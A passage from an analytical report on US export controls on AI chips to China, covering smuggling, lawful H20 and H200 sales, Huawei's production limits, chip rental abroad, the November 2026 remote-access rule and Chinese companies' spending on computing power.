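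Growing demand could explain part of it, since the same number of H100-equivalents covers a smaller share of a larger market. The quality gap could also contribute, because the H20 was much better suited to running models than to training them. More H100s were also available to divert. Annual totals can't separate these causes.

Lawful imports then nearly stopped. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had arrived under licence by November, providing roughly a quarter of the computing power that the H20 supplied in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's share of the market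 had fallen to zero by 2026.

### Chinese production

Chinese companies now provide most of the lawful supply. ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that they had sold chips equivalent to 904,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for 77% of this total. Alibaba's T-Head had sold 470,000 chips, but these were equivalent to only 70,500 H100s.

Huawei sold about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, according to MERICS. Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The Wire China cites a forecast from June that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips that year. MERICS reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000. The figures may differ partly because they define Chinese production differently, since the 910C relied heavily on foreign processors and memory.

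Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times as much computing power.

#### Processors and yield

Yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work. It falls exponentially as each piece of silicon gets larger:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

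At an illustrative defect rate of one per five square centimetres, about 26% of the 910C's 6.65-square-centimetre pieces would work, compared with about 45% of the 950's 4-square-centimetre pieces. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer would yield 28 good pieces for the 910C or 79 for the 950. Each chip needs two pieces, so a wafer would make 14 of the 910C or about 40 of the 950. Although the 950 is a weaker chip, Huawei would get nearly twice as much computing power from each wafer by making it.

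US and allied export controls limit SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, to older lithography machines that lower its yield and slow its production. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the advanced machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own until after 2030.

Even so, SMIC can probably make more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year.

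#### Memory

Huawei doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for those processors. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US government restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI calculates that this was enough for one to two million Ascends and expects it to run out in 2026.

Huawei's production for 2026 shows how much it still relies on foreign memory. In Epoch AI's estimate, 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that Chinese companies can make, and 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Each of these has about half the computing power of an H100:

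(750,000 + 240,000) × 0.5 ≈ 500,000 H100-equivalents

The other 380,000 H100-equivalents, more than 40% of the total, depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to fill the gap. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would then make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than in 2026. CXMT may already be behind that forecast. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. If so, either Huawei made fewer than 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM or some of the memory was not Chinese.

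### How large is the shortfall?

Nobody publishes a figure for how many chips Chinese companies want but can't get. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* says only that the gap between demand and supply continues to widen. According to Tom's Hardware, the firm had forecast in December 2025 that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026 and that Chinese suppliers would take about half of that market.

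That forecast gives a rough estimate of the shortfall in 2026. If Huawei still accounts for 77% of Chinese output, its 880,000 H100-equivalents imply about 1.1 million for all Chinese companies. If this is half the market, foreign chips should have supplied another 1.1 million, but licensed H200s supplied about 40,000. The shortfall would then be over a million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled in 2025.

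The true number could be quite different. TrendForce may have measured the market by revenue, in which case the foreign half would be larger in H100-equivalents, because Nvidia's chips give more computing power per dollar. But some of the demand has gone to data centres abroad.

ChinaTalk's separate estimate of China's computing power from the demand side can't show whether supply meets demand, because it starts from what companies actually do with their chips. It calculates that Chinese companies need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for the models they train and run, assumes that they use 20% of their total capacity on average, and arrives at 2.8 million, which matches ChinaTalk's count of the chips China owns or rents. But a company that can't get enough chips trains smaller models and turns customers away, and the estimate leaves out the work it would have done with more. The result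 also depends heavily on the 20% assumption, since a rate of 40% would halve it.

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a ten-day trip in 2026 to several leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that a lack of computing power is holding them back.

### Would lawful sales replace smuggling?

The case for selling China slightly older chips follows from Grunewald and Aird's guess about 2023. A company that can buy a good chip with a warranty at the normal price has little reason to pay double for a smuggled one without a warranty. Smugglers then lose customers, and the remaining customers pay less. The apparent fall in grey-market demand in July 2025 supports this argument, as does the interest in smuggled H200s when the lawful ones were stuck at the border.

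The case against accepts that some buyers would switch but points out that a lawful chip adds to China's computing power just as a smuggled one does. Suppose BIS licenses 500,000 H200s a year, and half of them go to companies that would otherwise have bought an equally powerful smuggled chip. Smuggling falls by 250,000 H100-equivalents, but China's total rises by 250,000. More generally:

added computing power = lawful sales × (1 − share that replaces smuggled chips)

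As long as each lawful chip replaces at most one equally powerful smuggled chip, lawful sales can't reduce China's total computing power. Allowing them makes sense if the aim is to reduce smuggling, but not if it is to limit what Chinese laboratories can do.

A chip like the H20 is a partial exception. A thousand H20s have as much memory bandwidth as about 1,200 H100s but the computing power of only 150. If a company that runs finished models buys a thousand H20s instead of 1,200 smuggled H100s, it can serve just as many customers, and China ends up with over a thousand fewer H100-equivalents of computing power. But this works only for buyers who want bandwidth. Many apparently did not in 2024, when smugglers moved more than 100,000 chips even though Nvidia sold a million H20s.

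Letting China buy better chips would draw more customers away from smugglers, but it would also weaken the export controls more. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, says the H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, looked at the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China. It estimates that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, so few Chinese laboratories would still need smugglers. But IFP also estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and nobody smuggled, and less than 4 times as much if it approved the B30A.

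Lawful sales could also leave fewer chips for US companies. IFP argues in a separate analysis that making H200s for China uses capacity that would otherwise almost certainly serve US customers, because chipmakers are short of advanced wafers, memory and packaging. Some customers were offering twice the regular price to secure supplies.

For lawful supply to replace smuggling, buyers also have to trust that it will last. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate about the H200, describes fears that Washington could cut off supplies again. A company that fears this might buy every H200 it can lawfully get and still keep its smuggling contacts.

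The H200, a much better chip than the H20, could have tested the argument for lawful sales, but 40,000 of them were far too few to meet a shortfall that may have exceeded a million H100-equivalents.

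## Renting chips abroad instead of smuggling them

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy enough good chips at home could lawfully rent them abroad instead. A laboratory in Shenzhen, for example, could rent Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre, train a model on them over the internet and download the result. This is called remote access, meaning the use of chips outside China by a customer that is in China or has an owner there. A company that can lawfully rent Nvidia B300s in Malaysia has less reason to pay a smuggler for them.

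US law allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad because it controlled the movement of chips, not the sale of computing time. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But supplying controlled chips to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad required a licence, so Chinese companies rented from foreign owners. Caijing warned in August 2026 that a Chinese tenant could still break US law if it was on a US sanctions list, hid its identity behind a shell company, or moved the chips to China.

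### Reasons to own chips instead

Grunewald and Aird gave two reasons why a Chinese company might prefer a smuggled chip to a rented one: a renter could lose access overnight, and renting usually costs more than buying. The concern about losing access proved justified in November 2026, although existing customers got 90 days' notice.

Renting can also be slow and awkward. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists limited allocations, delays on long-distance connections, little freedom to customise the system, and queues. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 60 hard drives of data in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, and colleagues at home had begun preparing for the trip eight weeks earlier.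 Chinese companies later switched to working remotely, so the inconvenience did not stop them from renting.

Data security seems to have affected where Chinese companies rented chips more than whether they rented them. They could also rent chips inside the United States, and *China's Nvidia Loophole* (Gardizy) reported that some large companies did so or tried to. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks most prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

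Some companies may want their chips nearby. DeepSeek has insisted on training in China, according to Huxiu. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek built a model with thousands of Nvidia chips that had been dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it "far-fetched".

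The cost comparison has changed a great deal. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, gives hourly rents from an index kept by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up. The next table compares them with the price of a smuggled eight-chip server:

| Date | Rent per B300 per hour | A year's rent for eight | Price of a server in China | Years of rent that would buy it |
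|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $4.55 | $319,000 | $570,000 | 1.8 |
| End of October 2026 | $7.72 | $541,000 | $2.5–2.8 million | 4.6–5.2 |
| 24 November 2026 | $7.19 | $504,000 | $3.0 million | 6.0 |

In late 2025, a company that kept its chips in heavy use could recover the price of a smuggled server in under two years, not counting electricity and other running costs. Renting was legal but more expensive, which helps explain why smuggling grew even though Chinese companies could rent.

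By November 2026 renting was cheaper than buying a smuggled server. If a server lasts four years, renting the same capacity for that long would cost about $2.2 million at October's price, so a company that could rent freely should not have paid a smuggler $2.8 million. Either buyers could not rent enough, or they had strong reasons to keep their work in China. The comparison is rough because the server prices are mostly asking prices and Chinese tenants may pay more than the index. But it suggests that renting had stopped holding down the price of smuggled chips even before BIS restricted it.

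### How large the rental channel grew

In October 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power from chips rented abroad and about 22% from smuggled chips (정 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, a Korean news report). IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so each source accounts for roughly a million.

ChinaTalk's figures also imply about a million rented H100-equivalents, which is what remains of its 2.8 million total after subtracting Chinese-made, lawfully imported and smuggled chips. Huxiu cites an estimate of a million too, with about three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

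Much of the growth was in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Huxiu reports that the computing equipment in Johor's data centres drew 10 megawatts in 2021 and 900 megawatts in 2025. Some of that capacity serves customers from outside China, so these figures don't measure Chinese renting alone.

The largest Chinese technology companies made heavy use of chips rented abroad. Carnegie found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many companies trained models abroad, where they could get better chips, and ran the finished models at home. Caijing's sources described this as a compromise. The split suited Chinese chips, which are weakest at training.

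Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that two US cloud companies, Google and Microsoft, also offered Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, of training on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to get around US controls. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS then began mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad. The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 in January for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over remote access, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

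Chinese companies expected restrictions. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that by early November Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies. A few days later, Reuters, citing three unnamed people, described a wider rush to reserve capacity abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) adds that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity.

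### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

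#### Licences for data centres with Chinese customers

Anyone who supplies controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The requirement also applies when the computing power goes to companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. BIS will review applications case by case.

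Dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can rent out before it reaches the threshold:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 759 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

The B300s would fit in 28 servers, which would cost about $15 million at the US price. A cluster at the threshold is small for training. It would take about 2.6 years to train a model like GPT-4, assuming the same training takes three months on 25,000 A100s.

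A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting a little computing power from each of many data centres. The rule partly prevents this because, as Morrison Foerster explains, BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Training usually needs that kind of link. But a company can serve customers by running copies of a finished model in unlinked data centres, so the rule restricts training much more than serving customers.

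The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive and passes the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes contestable claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, which gives operators another reason to be cautious.

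Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police, because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models and an outsider can't easily tell what a renter is computing.

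#### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a distributor in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to sell the chips to a data centre in Johor.

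Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need a licence as long as the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft could still equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. A smuggler might use a US front company, but the reports would give BIS a record of where the chips were supposed to go.

BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and further export controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule.

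### Nvidia's limits on its customers

Nvidia began restricting renting before BIS did. In early November, Downing reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) described cloud companies rushing to respond.

Unlike BIS's limit on computing power, a limit on the share of revenue would let a cloud company rent more chips to Chinese tenants as its revenue from other customers grew. A company with $100 million in revenue could earn $49 million of it by renting Chinese tenants about 725 B300s for a year at October's price, more than three times the BIS threshold. The limit would be hardest on small companies built around a single Chinese tenant.

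After the rule came out, sellers went further than either limit. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers told smaller AI cloud companies they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. The Financial Times also reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore be unable to get new chips even if BIS would grant a licence.

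### The first effects

The thousands of B300s once meant for Chinese tenants were put up for sale within ten days of the rule, though these offers may not have led to sales. Stan cites three people who described the offers to CNBC. One of them, Jack Duhamel, who runs the marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge came directly from the rule. One seller told GPU Mart that it was selling because of the rule.

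Operators of Asian data centres with spare capacity also began looking for tenants in the United States and western Europe. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said the operators included companies that had been selling to Tencent. He expected rents to keep falling, though some of the 7% fall since October may have come before the rule. Rents were still nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, and new orders for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so operators that lose Chinese tenants should be able to replace them fairly easily.

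Investors pulled back too. DAMAC, a company from the United Arab Emirates that reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Huxiu reports that lenders froze loans to some projects in Southeast Asia and that Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease of B300s in Indonesia. At October's price, $150 million would have rented about 2,200 B300s for a year, ten times the threshold.

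Chinese laboratories expect that losing access to computing power abroad would hurt them. Moonshot thinks the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year.

### Will the rule increase smuggling?

#### More demand for smuggled chips

Smuggling might increase because Chinese companies still want the computing power they can no longer rent. IFP expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if earlier trends continued. If the rule stopped that growth but left existing rentals alone, Chinese companies would have 1.8 million fewer H100-equivalents than expected. Replacing a quarter of that shortfall with smuggled chips would take another 450,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025. If BIS also refused licences for existing rentals, a quarter of the shortfall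 would be 700,000.

A quarter may be too high. Replacing the 2,200 B300s in Moonshot's Indonesian lease would take about 280 smuggled servers, which would cost over $800 million at December's asking price. Few start-ups can pay that up front. Instead of smuggling, companies can also use Huawei's chips, apply for licences, hide their identity from a foreign data centre or train smaller models.

But a laboratory can use smuggled chips without buying them. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Chinese cloud companies that buy smuggled servers and rent them out could spread the cost over many customers and several years.

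Rents rose inside China after mid-November while US rents fell, which is the best early sign that demand has shifted. The number of B300s in China can't have changed much in so short a time, so rents there probably rose because customers had lost access abroad or expected to lose it.

#### Fewer chips to divert

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of buying smuggled ones, but the rental market may have increased smuggling because it also made chips easier to divert. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia could buy thousands of chips without attracting suspicion because they had real tenants, many of them Chinese. A smuggler could buy in bulk under the same cover, and US officials suspect that Megaspeed did so.

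The country licences and Nvidia's halt to shipments cut the flow of new chips into the region. This could matter a great deal, because the expensive servers that SemiAnalysis found in customs data reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia. Smugglers would have to find other routes. C4ADS identified one through India, which is not among the five countries, but a smuggler who moves there has to find new buyers, warehouses and officials willing to ignore the smuggling.

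In the short run, the rule may instead increase the supply of chips to smugglers. According to Huxiu, Chinese companies were renting about 750,000 H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia, and the halt does not remove those chips. Owners who lose their Chinese tenants can look for new ones, sell the servers lawfully or sell them to smugglers. Some will be tempted to sell to smugglers because a server is worth several times as much in Shenzhen as in the United States. The B300s offered for resale could also be smuggled before they reach their new users.

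Smuggling could therefore rise during the winter and fall later in 2027, as owners dispose of their spare servers and fewer new ones arrive. That depends on BIS refusing doubtful licences and on Nvidia continuing to limit shipments. If BIS grants those licences or Nvidia stops limiting shipments, smugglers will have more customers and a steady supply.

#### Evidence that would settle it

The number of servers entering China would be a better guide than the Shenzhen price. If China's recorded imports of expensive servers from Southeast Asia fall in 2027 and no other route makes up the difference, the supply effect is larger. If imports rise, the lost rentals are probably driving more smuggling.

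The dates may help to separate the two effects. Shipments to Southeast Asia began to shrink in November, but existing tenants can stay until 17 February. A fall in imports in December and January would therefore point to a shortage of chips to divert, and a jump after February would suggest that former tenants were turning to smugglers. Companies that buy early because they expect to lose access would make these effects harder to tell apart.

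Tracing the resold B300s by serial number, if Nvidia or BIS could do it, would also help. If the chips turned up in data centres in the United States and Europe, the rule would have moved them out of smugglers' reach, but if many turned up in China, it would have added to the smuggling it was meant to stop.

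## What Chinese buyers are willing to spend

A B300 server can sell for $3 million in Shenzhen only if a buyer has the money and expects to earn it back. Grunewald and Aird argue that bigger budgets increase smuggling because buyers accept a higher premium, want more chips than they can get legally, and tolerate more non-financial drawbacks.

A rise in demand can cause a much larger percentage rise in the shortfall that smugglers could fill. If buyers want a million chips and lawful suppliers can provide only 900,000, a 20% rise in demand triples the shortfall from 100,000 to 300,000. Grunewald and Aird write that buyers with large budgets may also choose smuggled chips because they are faster, even when lawful ones offer more computing power per dollar.

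### Capital spending by the large platforms

The best public measure of Chinese buyers' budgets is capital spending, or what companies pay for long-lived assets such as data centres and servers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the largest budget in China. *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) relays reports that ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027.

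Alibaba and Tencent publish quarterly figures. The table converts them at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar and adds figures for the four largest US spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) from 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026).

| Company | Period | Capital spending | Same period in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 2026 (under discussion) | Up to $70 billion | Under $35 billion |
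| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | $10.1 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Alibaba | July to September 2026 | $7.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Tencent | July to September 2026 | $12.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Four US companies together | 2026 (expected) | Up to $725 billion | – |

If Alibaba and Tencent kept up their third-quarter pace for a year and ByteDance spent the full $70 billion, the three would spend about $150 billion, a fifth of the US total. This estimate is probably a little high. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent called its payments in the second and third quarters abnormally high, though it expects them to stay near that level through 2027.

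Some of the increase in spending buys no extra computing power. Alibaba attributed its 60% rise partly to more expensive chip components and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The money also doesn't all go to Nvidia's chips. ByteDance was putting a larger share of its budget into Chinese chips, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026).

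The companies are spending more than their businesses bring in. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus 69 billion yuan (about $10 billion) in the third quarter. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates that Tencent prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing power and that its free cash flow would otherwise have been positive. ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion in September. It had asked for $20 billion, but banks offered more than $30 billion (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). It also got a lower interest margin than on its previous foreign loan, so lenders were not yet worried about its AI spending.

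### The revenue behind the spending

Renting out computing power is already profitable for Alibaba. Its cloud revenue grew by 53% in the third quarter, and the division's adjusted operating profit more than doubled, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Revenue from AI-related products reached $2.7 billion and had at least doubled year on year for 13 consecutive quarters. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years.

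The companies' own AI products are growing fast but losing money. Tencent's WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for office work, had over 10 million daily users by early November and processed more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million per user. Its third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). But WorkBuddy and Tencent's other new AI products reduced the company's operating profit by about $2.3 billion. Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps lost $1.6 billion on revenue of about $660 million.

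Because the companies are losing money, much of their demand depends on what they expect to earn later. A bank or shareholder that stopped believing in those earnings could quickly reduce that demand.

### The H200 requests

In July 2026 the Chinese government was considering letting companies buy perhaps 200,000 H200s. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) cites a report by The Information that companies had requested more than twice that number, which implies requests for more than 400,000. That is about ten times the number that had arrived under licence by November, and not far below Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled in 2025.

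The requests could overstate demand, because a company that expects officials to cut its request has reason to ask for more than it needs. But companies had to explain why they needed the chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The companies could easily have afforded the chips. At $31,000 each, roughly what an H200 cost in China in 2025, 400,000 chips would cost about $12 billion, a twelfth of the three platforms' combined annual spending.

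The figure measures demand for legally sold chips at an ordinary price. Fewer companies would want an H200 at several times that price, and some would refuse a smuggled one at any price.

### Who buys smuggled chips

The large platforms have by far the most money, but they can use smuggled chips without importing any themselves. 财经杂志 describes a former investment banker who built a data centre in Guizhou with friends. It holds about 512 H200, 128 H100 and 64 B300 servers, all rented by an unnamed large internet company. Nvidia could not lawfully sell H100s or B300s to China, so at least those servers had probably been smuggled.

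Data-centre builders like these need a lot of capital up front. The H200 servers alone would have cost $128 million at the 2025 price in China of about $250,000 each. The builders can pay because a tenant with a much larger budget rents the whole building. The banker most regretted not buying more servers while they were cheap.

AI start-ups have smaller budgets and mostly rent. Moonshot's Indonesian lease costs $150 million, enough to rent about 2,200 B300s for a year. At $3 million a server, the same money would buy only 400, although Moonshot would own those chips and could use them for several years.

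Universities have largely lost out to richer buyers. In a talk at Tsinghua University, *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群*, 武 (2025) quotes a physicist's complaint that quantitative trading firms had bid second-hand A100s up to 200,000 yuan each (about $28,000) in early November 2025. That is nearly three times the price per chip implied by reports from June 2026, so it may have been a brief peak or an unusual deal. The physicist's group chose AMD's chips and open software instead, partly to spend its time on research rather than on raising money. Procurement records searched by C4ADS show that some universities still buy.

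There is less evidence about public bodies. The 32 B300s reported on China Telecom's network would fill only four servers. A middleman told Caijing that someone claiming to represent a local fire-protection association had asked him for B300s but stopped replying when he requested proof of funds.

Speculators' budgets depend on the price they expect to resell at, so their demand can disappear as soon as they think prices will fall, whereas a laboratory still needs computing power. It is hard to tell how much of the demand in Shenzhen comes from speculators. The same middleman had nearly as much trouble finding real buyers as real servers, and one customer sent him a fake bank statement. The asking price of $3 million may therefore be more than most companies with a use for the server would pay.

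### What a $3 million server must earn

A server with eight B300s repays its price when each chip earns:

revenue per chip per hour = price of the server ÷ (8 × hours of paid use)

A year has 8,760 hours. If customers pay for every one of them, each chip must earn:

| Working life | Server at $550,000 | Server at $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.62 an hour | $14.27 an hour |
| 4 years | $1.96 an hour | $10.70 an hour |
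| 5 years | $1.57 an hour | $8.56 an hour |

If customers use the server only 80% of the time, the hourly cost per chip of a $3 million server kept for four years rises from $10.70 to $13.38. Electricity adds much less, about 20 cents an hour for a chip that needs two kilowatts, including cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November. An advertisement from the rental marketplace Clore.ai, *Got a B300?*, offered owners $4.77 to $5.80 an hour in mid-2026. At those rents, a smuggled server would not earn back $3 million even in five years of constant use. Its owner would have to charge about twice the November rent to meet Wu's three-year target.

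AI chips may rent for more in China than in the US. Published rents are only a guide, since *What does a B300 cost?* (computedesk, 2026) found that listed prices were misleading about what customers paid in larger private deals.

A company that sells its own model's output can earn more per chip than one that rents the chip out. If a B300 earned the $17.60 an hour that DeepSeek reported for each Huawei Ascend, a $3 million server would earn back its price in about 2.4 years. A B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT, so it might earn twice as much, which would shorten the time to 15 months. These estimates use revenue rather than profit, and few companies run models as efficiently as DeepSeek or can keep their chips as busy. Still, a buyer who cannot get chips any other way could reasonably pay a price that would make no sense for a company that rents them out.

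The buyer also has to guess what computing power will be worth in a few years. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that spot rents for B200s rose 28% between May and November 2026, but rents on two-year contracts rose only 14%, so customers and owners seem to expect the shortage to ease. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment prices to fall substantially in 2028.

Resale can make up for low rent. An owner who could sell the server for $1 million after three years would need only $9.51 an hour in rent from each chip. But if prices fall as Lau expects, the owner may not get that much for the server.

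### A slower economy and falling share prices

Alibaba and Tencent increased their capital spending even though parts of their older businesses are weak. Alibaba's revenue from e-commerce in China fell by 5% in the third quarter of 2026, and Tencent's net profit rose by only 0.3%. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird worried that China's falling exports, falling consumer prices and low consumer confidence would make companies cut their spending on chips. The weak economy may instead have encouraged the two companies to spend more, since AI was one of the few areas where they could find fast growth.

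ByteDance has also kept spending as its profits fell. Its revenue grew by around 30% in the first half of 2026, but its net profit slipped to $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 had not visibly changed these plans by late November. Alibaba said it might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity, but it attributed this to changing government policies on computing power and still expected to invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028. A longer fall in share prices could have more effect by making money harder to raise. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares in August to pay for AI, and ByteDance arranged its loan in September, both before the worst of the fall.

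### Do more efficient models need fewer chips?

Lau says the computing efficiency of training and running models is doubling every year. At that rate, Tencent would need only half as many chips next year to answer the same requests. Tencent's new WeChat assistant, Xiaowei, shows how large the saving can be. It uses a small specialised model, and Tencent expects that offering it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost less per quarter than its older chatbot, Yuanbao, did earlier in 2026.

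The reply is that people use more AI when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The outcome depends on how much usage grows:

chips needed = tokens processed × computing power per token ÷ computing power per chip

If each token takes half as much computing power, fewer chips are needed unless usage at least doubles. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that the cost per token had fallen almost 60% since May. If this was entirely because each token took less computing power, usage would have had to grow to about 2.5 times its May level to keep chips equally busy. Cloud companies were reportedly at full capacity and GPU rents had risen, so usage seems to have grown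 at least that much.

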